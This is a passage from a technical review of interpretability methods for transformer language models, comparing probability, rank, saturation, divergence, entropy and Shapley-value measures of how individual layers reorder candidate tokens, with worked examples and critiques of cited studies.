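In layer D, the rival and X swap probabilities. D has the largest logit difference and the largest KL divergence in the table, although the target is still second and exactly as probable as before. The logit difference is high because it tracks the original rival, which X has replaced as the strongest other token. If X were the named rival, the change would be −0.98. A researcher can avoid this problem by comparing the target with the strongest other token at each reading. The target's lead then changes by 0.68 for A, 0.47 for B, 0.33 for C and 0 for D, which agrees with the changes in rank. The KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a change helped the target.

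These cases suggest a classification of reordering layers:

| Kind of reordering layer | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion at constant probability | A rival loses probability to tokens that stay below the target | B |
| Promotion at a loss | The target loses probability, but the rival loses more | C |
| Reshuffle among the others | Other tokens change places and the target keeps its rank | D |
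| Demotion at constant probability | Another token gathers probability from the rest and passes the target | B in reverse |

A layer that lowers both the target's rank and its probability also fits the definition, but in that case both increases are negative. A layer that lowers the target's rank without changing its probability is easier to miss. For example, if a layer turned B's output back into the starting distribution, the target would lose first place, but both increases would again be zero.

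A real layer is unlikely to score exactly zero. But a layer similar to B that raised the target's probability from 0.30 to 0.31 would score only 0.01 on probability increase, even though it changed which token ranks first. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) looks for changes of order in real models by ranking the answer options at every layer.

### When a later layer sharpens the distribution

Suppose a later layer multiplies every logit by 4. This raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales the results so they add to one. The ranking stays the same, but higher-ranked tokens gain probability relative to lower-ranked ones.

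| Earlier layer | Target just after the earlier layer | Target after the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.233 |
| A | 0.460 | 0.824 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.463 |
| C | 0.260 | 0.291 |
| D | 0.300 | 0.233 |

Layer B doubles the target's final probability by reducing the competition from other tokens. The target's fourth power is 0.0081 with or without B, but the other three tokens' fourth powers total only 0.0094 with B, whereas the rival's alone is 0.0256 without it. Layer C also raises the target's final probability, despite the lower reading in between. Layer D makes no difference, because the later layer treats the rival and X alike.

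Whether B helps the target depends on the later layer. If that layer halved the logits instead, B would lower the target's final probability from 0.280 to 0.275.

Real models have components that act somewhat like the later layer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies final-layer neurons that change how evenly the model spreads its probability, with little effect on the top token. These neurons work through the scale of the final LayerNorm, and Baroni and colleagues found that the neurons lose this effect in models without LayerNorm. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) also suggests that the last layer sharpens the prediction, but by removing features that add noise. Removing them would change the logits unevenly, so it could also reorder the candidates.

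Sharpening can't reorder tokens, so *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) uses token order to test whether self-training had changed more than a model's confidence. The model was given the same 240 contexts before and after training, and its top token differed by a clear margin on seven of them, so training had changed more than confidence.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

In the constructed example, the two layers together raise the target's probability from 0.300 to 0.463. Scoring by probability increase credits the later layer with the whole 0.163 increase and B with none of it. But the later layer would have lowered the target's probability to 0.233 if B hadn't first made the target the top candidate.

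Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, are a way to divide a joint result among the members of a team. As Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, describe the method, you assemble the team one player at a time, record how much each player adds on joining, and average over all possible orders:

share of i = average over orders of [v(i and the players before it) − v(the players before it)]

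Here the players are the two layers, and v(S) is the target's final probability when the model runs only the layers in S. An order is the sequence in which the calculation adds layers to S. The model always runs the layers in their usual sequence, with B below the later layer.

| Order of joining | B adds | Later layer adds |
|---|---|---|
| B first | 0 | 0.163 |
| Later layer first | 0.229 | −0.067 |
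| Average (Shapley value) | 0.115 | 0.048 |

In both joining orders, and in their average, the scores add up to 0.163, apart from rounding. The layer that joins second, whether that is B or the later layer, gets all the benefit of combining the two. The Shapley value splits that benefit equally between them.

The first row also shows what the logit lens measures, because a reading after layer l skips every later layer and so equals v of the first l layers. The probability increase therefore measures a layer's contribution when layers are added from bottom to top. Removing one layer from the complete model measures its contribution when it is added last.

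Frye and colleagues list four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies. The shares add up to the total, and if value functions are combined linearly, the shares combine in the same way. A player that adds nothing to any set gets nothing, and two players that add the same amount to every set get equal shares. B adds nothing to the empty set but adds 0.229 to the set that contains the later layer, so the conditions don't require its share to be zero.

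*Compositional RL* (2026), which scores language models that work in teams, defines a model's strength as its Shapley value because no other rule meets the four conditions. This argument is less convincing for layers. Splitting a joint benefit equally is a reasonable convention, but the conditions contain no information about how the network works.

Frye and colleagues, who study input features, object to the demand for equal treatment. They propose giving more weight to orders in which known causes come before their effects. On census data, they put causes such as age and sex before consequences such as marital status. Sex then had the largest share in a model's prediction of income, although its ordinary Shapley value was fairly small. Its share grew because their method fills in missing features with values that are likely given the known ones, so knowing someone's sex already provides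 information about the other features.

Bottom-to-top order puts causes first in the same sense, but with layers it puts those causes at a disadvantage. The calculation skips a missing later layer instead of estimating what it would do, so B gets no credit for what it makes possible. The causal argument for this order therefore doesn't apply to layers.

Shapley values also don't settle which quantity to divide. The same two layers get different shares for different outcomes:

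| Outcome | B | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability | 0.115 | 0.048 |
| Target's log probability | 0.342 | 0.091 |
| Logit difference, target minus rival | 1.733 | 0.177 |
| Whether the target ranks first (1 or 0) | 1 | 0 |

B's share of the total ranges from about 70% to 100%. The later layer scores zero in the last row because multiplying the logits never changes which token ranks first.

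### Shapley values for the layers of real models

Two layers form only four sets to evaluate, but the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B form 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. In *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) approximate the Shapley values by switching only a layer and its nearest neighbours on and off while the rest of the model runs normally. With windows of five layers, this takes 512 sets.

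They also defend the shortcut on the grounds that a model running only its first and last layers fails because most of its processing is missing, so the result reveals little about either layer. This is a fair criticism of full Shapley values, but it applies more strongly to probability increases in early layers. A logit lens reading after layer 2 is the output of a model with only its first two layers, and the bottom-to-top order scores early layers only with most of the model missing.

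Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, estimated the value of each attention and MLP sublayer by removing up to four neighbouring sublayers at a time and measuring accuracy on six question-answering tests. The three highest-valued sublayers accounted for 29.1% of the total value in Llama 3 8B, 37.0% in Llama 3 70B and 37.5% in Mixtral 8x7B, a model whose MLPs consist of several alternative experts. All three were near the bottom of the stack in each model, and in Llama 3 8B they were both sublayers of the first layer and the MLP of the second.

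This is almost the reverse of Yu and Ananiadou's result, which used probability increases and pointed to neurons in the deepest layers of Llama-7B. The comparison is loose, because Zhang and colleagues divided accuracy among sublayers, while Yu and Ananiadou scored neurons by the target's probability. But the difference makes sense, because every later layer depends on the first, so removing the first can ruin the answer even if it adds nothing readable. When Zhang and colleagues removed just one of the top-scoring sublayers, accuracy often fell to the level of guessing.

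The team's values aren't close to full Shapley values because they leave out all sets with many missing sublayers. The team says this inflates the values but preserves their order. That seems plausible if badly damaged models do no better than chance, but it is an assumption about sets the team didn't run.

*All for 1-Bit* (2026), a paper on compressing models, explains that the choice of sets wouldn't matter if the layers' effects were independent and additive. A layer would then add the same amount to every set, and its probability increase, removal effect and Shapley value would agree, but transformer layers don't meet that condition.

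### "No rise, so no contribution"

There is a simple argument for giving layer B nothing:

1. A layer contributes to the prediction of a token only if it makes the token more probable.
2. The logit lens shows how probable the token is before and after the layer.
3. The reading for the target is 0.30 both before and after layer B.
4. So layer B contributes nothing to the prediction of the target.

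Some methods' definitions reflect this reasoning. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines a component's contribution as the increase in probability it produces, and uses these contributions to detect answers that conflict with the documents a model is meant to rely on.

The definition gives awkward results for layers that only reorder the candidates. To divide an attention sublayer's contribution among its heads, Lu and colleagues multiply the total by a positive weight for each head, which is larger for heads that add more to the target's logit. If the sublayer behaves like B, the total is zero, so every head gets zero. If it behaves like C, the total is negative, so the head that adds the most to the target's logit gets the most negative share.

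They also leave the final normalisation out of the intermediate readings and count it as a separate component. Since normalisation rescales the vector, it can receive credit for enlarging a lead that earlier layers built, just as the later layer does in the example. These problems make the numbers hard to interpret as contributions, though a detector can still use them if they differ between good and bad answers.

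The best way to defend the argument is to narrow its conclusion. Nguyen says that a probability increase measures how much more of the token's probability the normalisation and unembedding can read out after a layer than before it. If the conclusion covers only what can be read out, zero is the right score for B. If the model stopped at that point and sampled a token from the distribution, it would produce the target 30% of the time with or without B, and its loss on the target would be the same.

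But models often don't draw tokens that way. In greedy decoding, which Columbia University's *COMS 4705* course notes describe, the model outputs the most probable token at each step. Greedy decoding would choose the rival just before B and the target just after it. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 multiplies the logits by 4, as the later layer in the example does, so the chance of producing the target is 0.233 before B and 0.463 after it. B leaves that chance unchanged only at a temperature of 1.

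For this reason, *LLM Microscope* (2025) treats a token's rank as a more direct signal of what a model will produce than the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 may rank first after "The", where many words could follow, but not after "Harriet Tub". But the model doesn't choose a token at layer B, so B's promotion of the target affects a greedy choice only if the promotion survives to the output. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first partway through the stack.

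A more basic problem is that the argument uses "more probable" in two senses. If premise 1 is about the final output, it is reasonable, but the readings just before and after B don't show how B affects that output. In the two-layer example, B raises the target's final probability from 0.233 to 0.463. If premise 1 is about the reading just after the layer, B fails the test, but only because the premise excludes any contribution that later layers turn into probability.

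Nguyen accepts this drawback and says that a score can't both capture total effects and add up to the change in probability. In the example, the total effects of B and the later layer are 0.229 and 0.163, which add up to 0.392, but the probability changes by only 0.163. Shapley values take later layers into account and still add up to the change, but B's value of 0.115 is only half its total effect.

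Philosophers have met a similar difficulty with the theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), which hold that causes change the probabilities of their effects. Northcott (2009), in *Natural-born determinists*, notes that defining a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect has two kinds of counterexample: causes that lower the probability, and events that raise it without being causes. Whether layer C is an example of the first kind depends on which two probabilities we compare. The target's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.26 when C acts, but its final probability is 0.291 with C and 0.233 without it.

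## Measures based on rank and on the whole distribution

To detect layers that reorder tokens, researchers track the target's rank or compare whole distributions, but these measures also have limitations. The table shows four of these measures for the invented layers A to D from the previous section. As before, a later layer multiplies every logit by 4 to produce the final output.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
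|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in one divided by the target's rank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Top-two tokens shared with the final output, before → after | 2 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
| KL divergence from the final output, before → after | 0.66 → 0.35 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.11 → 0.00 | 1.03 → 0.32 |
| Change in entropy | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 |

Only the first row tracks the target. The overlap of the top two tokens doesn't change for A, although A changes which token ranks first. The KL divergence falls most for D, which has no effect on the target, and entropy doesn't change for D.

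### Rank and rank thresholds

The target's rank improves whenever it overtakes more tokens than overtake it, and measuring rank doesn't require choosing a rival token for comparison. But rank ignores the size of a lead. A target ranks first whether it has 40.1% against the second token's 40.0% or 90% against 5%. Far down the list, thousands of tokens have almost the same tiny probability, so a negligible change in the target's logit can move it by a thousand places. *LLM Microscope* notes that rank correlates only loosely with probability at intermediate layers.

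Average ranks need care for the same reason. If the target ranks first on 99 prompts and 50,000th on one, its mean rank is about 501. Averaging the reciprocal rank (one divided by the rank) avoids this problem. The reciprocal rank rises by 0.5 when the target moves from second place to first, but by only 0.001 when it moves from 1,000th to 500th, so the average mostly reflects changes near the top.

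Another measure is the first layer at which the target reaches a chosen rank. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, measured this with the tuned lens, using the model's own final choice as the target. When that choice was a determiner, such as "the", it first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached rank 1 closer to layer 20.

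They also studied factual answers that take several tokens, such as "New York City", and kept only the cases the model got right. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached rank 1 around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. This is plausible because "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text.

The earliest crossing, the layer where the correct answer first reaches rank one, does not reflect anything that happens in later layers, including the loss of first place. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) measured the gap between this layer and the layer from which the correct answer stays at rank one. The model had to answer questions from several documents, only one of which was relevant. The average gap was widest when the relevant document was in the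 middle of the input. The correct answer then reached rank one about as early as it did with the document elsewhere, but took many more layers to stay there.

### Saturation layers

A saturation layer marks the last change instead of the first appearance. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) defines the first saturation layer as the one after which the top token stays the same up to the output. More generally, the k-th saturation layer is the one after which the token in k-th place no longer changes. In the paper's illustration from the 48-layer GPT2-XL, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

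Saturation layers directly reflect reordering, but they are as sensitive to narrow leads as rank is. If a token leads from layer 10 onwards except at layer 40, where a rival narrowly passes it, its saturation layer is 41. The measure also doesn't capture changes in probability after saturation, even if the leading token goes from 30% to 99%.

Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, used the logit lens to measure the first saturation layer in six open models. More than half of the tokens settled in the top quarter of the layers in every model except the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where 33% did. In gpt-oss-20B, 85% of tokens settled in the top quarter, and the median token settled at 87% of the depth.

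The comparison between models is weak because Hu used nine prompts and let each model continue them by always choosing its most probable token. The Llama base model repeated itself, and one 2,048-token run contained only 45 distinct tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the repetition may explain why this model's tokens settled earlier.

*LayerLens*, a master's project (Rathi, 2026), defines "saturation" differently, as the first layer at which the true next token's rank stays the same for five layers in a row. A token that stays in 40th place for five layers and later rises to first would count as saturated at 40th. When the true next token rose sharply in rank only in the last quarter of the layers, the model's prediction was wrong 86.1% of the time, even with some credit for synonyms. This result doesn't apply to the rank of the model's own final choice, which ends in first place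 whether or not it is right.

Rathi also built an uncertainty score from these rank histories. It identified errors slightly better than the final probability did, with an AUROC of 0.815 against 0.778. But the comparison unfairly favors the score, because it requires the rank of the true next token, which nobody knows while a model is generating text.

### Do the top tokens settle in order?

Lioubashevski and colleagues found that, on average, the top token settles first, then the second, and so on through the fifth. They ran GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens from news articles and used the logit lens to find the saturation layers of the top five tokens at each position. They kept only positions where the top token settled within the first 85% of layers, so that enough layers remained to study the others.

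This order is only a tendency. To measure it, the team used a strict form of Kendall's tau:

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

C counts the pairs of places that settle in the expected order, and D counts the pairs that settle in reverse order or at the same layer. Tau averaged 0.187, which corresponds to about 59% of pairs in the expected order, and it was positive at 67% of positions. Because ties count toward D, a random order would score below zero on average. The result is therefore well above chance but far from a strict sequence.

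To explain the order, the team proposed that the model works through a series of tasks, first determining the top token, then switching to the second, and so on. They tested this idea in two ways.

In one test, a linear classifier predicted which of five tasks was current from the stream vector of a single layer. Every layer appeared equally often in each class of the training data, so the classifier could not rely on depth alone. It was right 91.4% of the time, against 20% for chance. However, the vectors of neighbouring layers are very similar, so this accuracy is convincing only if the split between training and test data kept all the vectors from each position together.

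In the other test, the team intervened on 200 pairs of nearby positions where GPT2-XL ended with the same top token, but the token settled at least ten layers apart. For example, the model predicted "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but the prediction settled at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". Copying the output of layer 25 at "wanted" into the input of layer 26 at "the" made the top token at "the" settle at layer 26. Across the pairs, vectors from the saturation layer or later often had this effect, while vectors from earlier layers almost never did.

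The team interprets this sharp change as a switch that moves the model on to the next task. But a vector from after saturation already ranks the shared final token first, so copying it puts that token on top immediately, and later layers may leave it there. The experiment shows that the copied vector is enough to determine the prediction, but not whether it does so by signaling that the task is finished or by giving the token a high score.

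The top four tokens also tended to settle in order in an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights. Its average tau was lower, at 0.082, but still above chance. The classifier reached 86.1% accuracy on this model, compared with 33.3% for chance among three tasks. A network with random weights has not learned a procedure for choosing tokens one at a time, so at least part of the order must have a source other than the switch.

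This order follows partly from the definition. When the first and second tokens swap, both places change at the same layer, so the second place can rarely settle before the first. The second place settles later than the first whenever the second and third tokens swap afterwards.

The spacing of the logits probably contributes too. If the highest of many random logits thin out roughly exponentially, the average gap between places k and k + 1 is proportional to 1/k, so the average gap below first place is twice the gap below second and three times the gap below third. The lower places have smaller gaps, so small random changes reorder them more easily.

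In an untrained network, the changes become smaller with depth. As Csordás and colleagues explain, every sublayer's output initially has about the same expected length, while the residual stream it is added to keeps growing. Each layer therefore changes the stream's direction less than the one before. Because the changes shrink and the gaps between scores are wider among the top-ranked tokens, the top rank tends to settle first, even without a mechanism that handles the tokens in turn.

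Training strengthens the order, so part of it may be learned. Confident predictions could also explain the difference, since they have an especially wide gap between the first- and second-ranked tokens. Comparing trained and untrained networks with similar gaps would help separate the two explanations.

How early a lower-ranked token settles is related to whether it is correct. Lioubashevski and colleagues looked at cases where GPT2-XL's top token was wrong. The second token was the true next token 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, but only 17% if the last layer determined it. The cases that settled early may have been easier to predict, so the difference doesn't show that the extra layers improved the second token.

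### Common words in the first layers

Rank and saturation measures depend on the lens's output at early layers, where the residual stream contains little context. Gupta and colleagues cut Wikipedia passages at random points, applied the tuned lens to every layer and grouped the top tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common, compared with about a third of the final predictions.

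They then calculated a "decision flip rate", the share of a layer's top tokens that differ from the model's final choice. At the first layer, the rate was about 80% for common tokens and close to 100% for tokens outside the 1,000 most common. If common tokens rank first at 75% of positions in that layer and a fifth of them match the final choice, those matches cover about 15% of all positions. This is less than half of the positions where the model finally predicts one of the ten most common tokens, so most of those predictions emerge in later layers.

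The flip rate counts a change in the top-ranked token even if the new top token's probability has not risen. But it compares one layer only with the output, so it doesn't identify the layer that made the change. If a token loses the top rank and then regains it, the flip rate counts no change. Like rank, it treats a switch between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities the same as a complete reversal.

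Gupta and colleagues describe the early readings as statistical guesses that the model makes when it lacks context. The guesses may instead come from the tuned lens. When a vector contains little useful information, the lens matches the final output best by staying close to the average frequency of each token. The top token would then be a common one whatever the model was doing. Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the lens's early advantage came from a constant also suggests this.

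In one of the team's checks, the logit lens, which has no trained part, gave the opposite result, with rare tokens ranking first most often in the early layers. The team attributes this to the logit lens's known failures in those layers. That explanation is reasonable, but the two lenses still don't confirm each other.

They also found that the tuned lens gave common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer did, and concluded that the lens doesn't unduly favour these tokens. This check isn't conclusive, because a lens that always returned the average frequencies would also pass it.

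They also argue that a bias from training should appear at every layer, because each layer's lens has the same training objective, yet common tokens dominate only in early layers. But a lens needs to rely on average token frequencies only where the vector contains little other information. Since the vectors become more informative with depth, such a bias should fade in later layers, as they observed.

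Their best evidence comes from retraining the lens on Pythia-6.9B with the influence of "the" on the training loss reduced 1,000-fold. Even then, "the" was the second most frequent top token in the early layers. This suggests that the vectors themselves are somewhat biased towards "the", though the test covers only one token.

The early readings reflect more than overall word frequencies. "The" makes up only 4% to 5% of the text, so a lens that always chose it would rarely agree with the model's final choice, but about a fifth of the common tokens chosen at the first layer remained the final choice. The findings suggest that an affine map can extract little more than word frequencies and some local context from the first layers. They don't show that the model itself makes a guess at that point, since it never uses the tuned lens's output.

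This also affects the early crossings of determiners. If common words rank first in most early readings, "the" will often reach rank 1 at layer 5, before the model has used the context to predict it. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the measurement with the last crossing of each threshold, so brief early leads can't be the whole explanation. But a default prediction that is correct stays at rank 1 in later layers, so its last crossing would also be early.

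### Overlap and divergence from the final output

Other measures compare a layer's reading with the final output without tracking a target token. Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B and measured the KL divergence between the two distributions and the number of tokens shared by their top-five lists.

Top-five overlap detects when new tokens enter the top five but ignores the order within it. The target could rise from fifth place to first without changing the score. Yet if the fifth and sixth tokens swap places by a tiny margin, the overlap falls from 100% to 80%. With lists of one token, the overlap is one minus the flip rate, so it does detect a change in the top token.

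The KL divergence of a reading q from the final output p weights each token by its final probability. It compares the probabilities token by token, so it responds to changes in their order and, unlike rank, to the size of each change. In the table at the start of this section, it falls from 0.24 to 0.08 across layer B, so that layer closes about two thirds of the gap to the final output.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the KL divergence dropped and the top-five overlap rose sharply from around the middle of the stack. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the output distribution.

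The logit lens decodes early layers badly, so based on the curves alone, the middle of the stack could be where the vectors become readable rather than where the prediction starts to form. The team's other measurements help here because they don't involve a lens. Around the same depth, layers switched from mostly writing against the direction of the stream, which weakens what is there, to writing along it, which strengthens it. Skipping the layers above that point also had little effect on later tokens. A real change in processing therefore seems likely, though the curves can't be used to determine how much of the later refinement consists of swaps among the top five.

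The curves come from the same ten school mathematics problems as the team's other main results. Each problem contains many token positions, so the averages include more than ten readings, but all from a few similar texts. Other Llama and Qwen models produce similar curves, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but these problems can't establish where refinement begins in news articles or conversation. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports the same general trend in models of protein sequences, where the KL divergence mostly falls with depth and the top-token overlap rises. In some of the largest models, the curves flatten earlier.

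The choice of divergence can change a result. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to find tokens that take many layers to predict. This measure, which DoLa also uses, is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It can't exceed the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, whereas KL divergence has no upper limit.

A token counted as "deep-thinking" if the divergence between its reading and the final output first fell to 0.5 in roughly the last 15% of the layers. The rule uses only the first crossing, so the reading may move away from the output again in later layers. The team sorted a model's answers to difficult questions into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens, and compared each group's share with its accuracy.

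For gpt-oss-120B on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the correlation was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 with the KL divergence. On HMMT, another competition, the correlations were 0.895 and 0.409. Each correlation comes from only five groups, so a single unusual group can change it greatly.

Chen and colleagues suggest that KL divergence is unstable because nearly flat early readings can make it artificially small. This doesn't follow from the formula for the direction they used. If the reading is uniform over gpt-oss's 201,088 tokens and the final output gives one token a probability of 1, the KL divergence is log(201,088), or about 12.2, far above the threshold.

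The threshold is a more likely cause, because the team kept it at 0.5 for both measures. Suppose again that the final output gives one token practically all the probability. With natural logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence falls to 0.5 once the reading gives that token about 12%, but the KL divergence reaches 0.5 only at about 61%. Under KL divergence, the reading therefore had to match the final output much more closely before the token counted as settled. Until someone compares the two measures with equivalent thresholds, the reversed sign is weak evidence against KL divergence.

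### Entropy

The entropy of a distribution is

H = −(sum over all tokens of p_i × log p_i)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and log V when all V tokens are equally likely. It doesn't depend on which token has which probability. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025) count this as an advantage, since the tokens in a vocabulary have no natural order. But it is a serious limitation when measuring a layer that reorders tokens. Layer D swaps the probabilities of two tokens, so the entropy stays the same. Layers A and B both move the target into first place, but A lowers the entropy and B raises it.

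Ali and colleagues use changes in entropy to track how many candidate tokens remain. They define the candidates at a layer as the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities sum to at least 60%. In four Llama and Gemma models, changes in entropy and changes in the number of candidates had rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88. Neighbouring layers also shared many candidates. The team therefore interprets rising entropy as the model expanding its set of candidates, and falling entropy as pruning.

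Entropy started high and gradually fell in GPT models. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and then fell near the output.

A high plateau may mean that the lens can't decode the vector, rather than that the model is considering many options. *PruneCD* found almost uniform early readings in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, equivalent to an even choice among about 127,000 tokens. A decoding failure explains these readings better than that many serious candidates would. The correlation with the number of candidates doesn't rule out a decoding failure, because both quantities come from the same logit lens distribution.

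Entropy is more informative alongside a measure that identifies tokens. In Hu's experiments, entropy rose and then fell partway through the layers, before the top token settled. This may mean that the model first narrows the candidates to a few tokens and then selects among them, so that many of the late changes are swaps between strong candidates. Entropy alone can't confirm this, because the few candidates in the middle layers may not yet include the final top token.

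## How models choose among answer options, layer by layer

Multiple-choice questions are the clearest real case of reordering, because the researcher knows the candidate tokens in advance. The model has to gather the options by making the letters A, B, C and D more likely than the rest of the vocabulary. It also has to order them so that one letter ranks above the other three.

The arithmetic separates the two steps exactly. Let g be the combined probability of the four letters and s the target's share of that total. The target's probability is then g × s, and so

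log-probability increase = change in log g + change in log s

Suppose the letters start with a combined 0.1% of the probability, divided equally. Gathering raises their total to 96%, and ordering raises the target's share of the letters' total from 25% to 90%. The table shows each step's score on three measures when gathering comes first and when ordering comes first.

| Step | Probability increase | Log-probability increase | Change in logit difference, target minus another letter |
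|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering first | 24.0 points | 6.87 | 0 |
| then ordering | 62.4 points | 1.28 | 3.30 |
| Ordering first | 0.07 points | 1.28 | 3.30 |
| then gathering | 86.3 points | 6.87 | 0 |

If ordering comes first, the probability increase gives ordering almost no credit. The log-probability increase doesn't depend on which comes first, but here it gives gathering five times as much credit as ordering. The logit difference credits only ordering.

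If two options hold all the probability, the target can overtake its rival only by rising above 50%. A layer can move the target into first place without changing the target's probability only if a third token gains the probability the rival loses.

### Gathering and ordering in Gupta and colleagues' experiments

Gupta and colleagues gave their four models a few worked examples, then a question with fixed answer options. The tasks included MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. They used the tuned lens to follow each option's average rank in the whole vocabulary. The valid options rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers, and the later layers mostly reordered them. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B's top-ranked letter kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive"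 ranked higher on average until the last layer.

The paper reports ranks but not probabilities for this experiment, so the probability increases can only be inferred. Four letters can fill the top four places with 2% each or with nearly 25% each, so in the gathering phase each letter's probability could have risen by anything from almost nothing to about 25 percentage points. In the ordering phase, the increase would depend on where the leading letter's probability went. If A lost probability to B and D, C could take first place with no increase in its own probability, as the target did across layer B in the earlier example.

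Some of this pattern could come from the tuned lens, which tends to predict the output early. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran a patching test without it. They ran the model on a sentiment question, saved one layer's vector at the position that produces the answer, and copied it into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. The remaining layers then ran normally. They counted how often the model answered with a letter, a sentiment word or something else.

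When the vector was copied in an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the letters. Copying it in a later layer made the model answer the MMLU exam question with "positive" or "negative". The copy replaces the vector at only one position, so attention in later layers can still retrieve the letters from the MMLU question at the other positions. After a certain depth, the later layers no longer do this.

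Lens errors in the middle layers could not have caused the switch, because the team looked only at the tokens that the model finally produced. The team separately used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the options filled all the top places. On average, this layer matched the switch in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but not in Llama 3 8B. In that model, "neutral" remained among the top sentiment words although it wasn't an option, and a lower-case letter sometimes took one of the top four places on MMLU. Requiring the options to fill every top place therefore put the transition too late.

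The patching test is good evidence about when the set of possible answers becomes fixed. It is much weaker evidence that the model fixes the set before choosing from it, because the team counted which set the answer belonged to, not which member the model chose. A model that did both at the same layer would give the same result.

### The Hard Decision Layer

*The Hard Decision Layer* directly examines how the answer options rank at each layer. The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models on 100 four-option questions from each of four question sets. At every layer, they used the logit lens to score the four answer letters and ranked them from 1 to 4, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. They then averaged the rank of the letter that the model finally chose. The "hard decision layer" is the one at which this average improves most.

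The printed formula has the opposite sign from the verbal definition. It picks the layer where the average rank after the layer minus the average rank before it is largest. Since rank 1 is best, that would be the layer where the final choice's average rank worsens most. The reported layers follow the verbal definition, so the mistake seems to affect only the formula.

These results are for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Accuracy is the share of questions where the correct letter ranks first among the four.

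| Model | Layer | Average rank of the final choice, before → at the layer | Accuracy, before → at the layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 → 1.01 | 26% → 87% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54 → 1.52 | 24% → 63% | 80% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45 → 1.73 | 30% → 56% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 → 1.36 | 45% → 68% | 76% |

Qwen's striking jump came at layer 25 on all four datasets. Mistral's jump also came at the same layer on every dataset. Llama's came at layer 18 on three datasets but at layer 23 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Granite's also shifted on SuperGPQA, by one layer.

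Every model has a hard decision layer under this definition, because its final choice must reach rank 1 at some layer. The size of the jump and how consistently it occurs at the same layer are more informative, and Qwen shows both much more clearly than the other models. In Llama on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average rank at the supposed decision layer was still 1.97, and accuracy rose by another 14 points in later layers.

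The paper also calls the layer invariant to fine-tuning. After further training on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per dataset, Qwen's layer stayed at 25, but Llama's moved from 23 to 18 on SuperGPQA, which brought it into line with the other datasets. The accuracies are a bigger problem for the idea that Llama decides at layer 18, because the gains from fine-tuning became readable only after that layer. On CommonsenseQA, fine-tuning raised Llama's final accuracy from 80% to 86%, but accuracy at layer 18 fell slightly, from 63% to 60%. MMLU-Pro showed the same pattern.

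The label format changed how sharp the jump was. On QASC, a set of science questions, both models kept the same layer with letters, digits and Roman numerals:

| Model and labels | Accuracy before the layer | At the layer | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, letters | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| Qwen, digits | 31% | 73% | 75% |
| Qwen, Roman numerals | 27% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama, letters | 28% | 59% | 74% |
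| Llama, digits | 43% | 68% | 71% |
| Llama, Roman numerals | 42% | 56% | 73% |

Qwen gained 20 points after its decision layer when the answer options had Roman numeral labels, compared with 2 points when they had letter labels. The researchers suggest that models may have seen fewer questions with Roman numeral labels in training.

The paper measures only how the letters rank against each other, so the probability increase again has to be inferred. The ranking gives some information about s but none about g. If the letters together had 0.1% of the probability at layer 25, moving the right one from rank 4 to rank 1 could add at most 0.1 percentage points to its probability. If they already had 96%, the same change could add most of its final probability.

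### Does the model decide at the jump?

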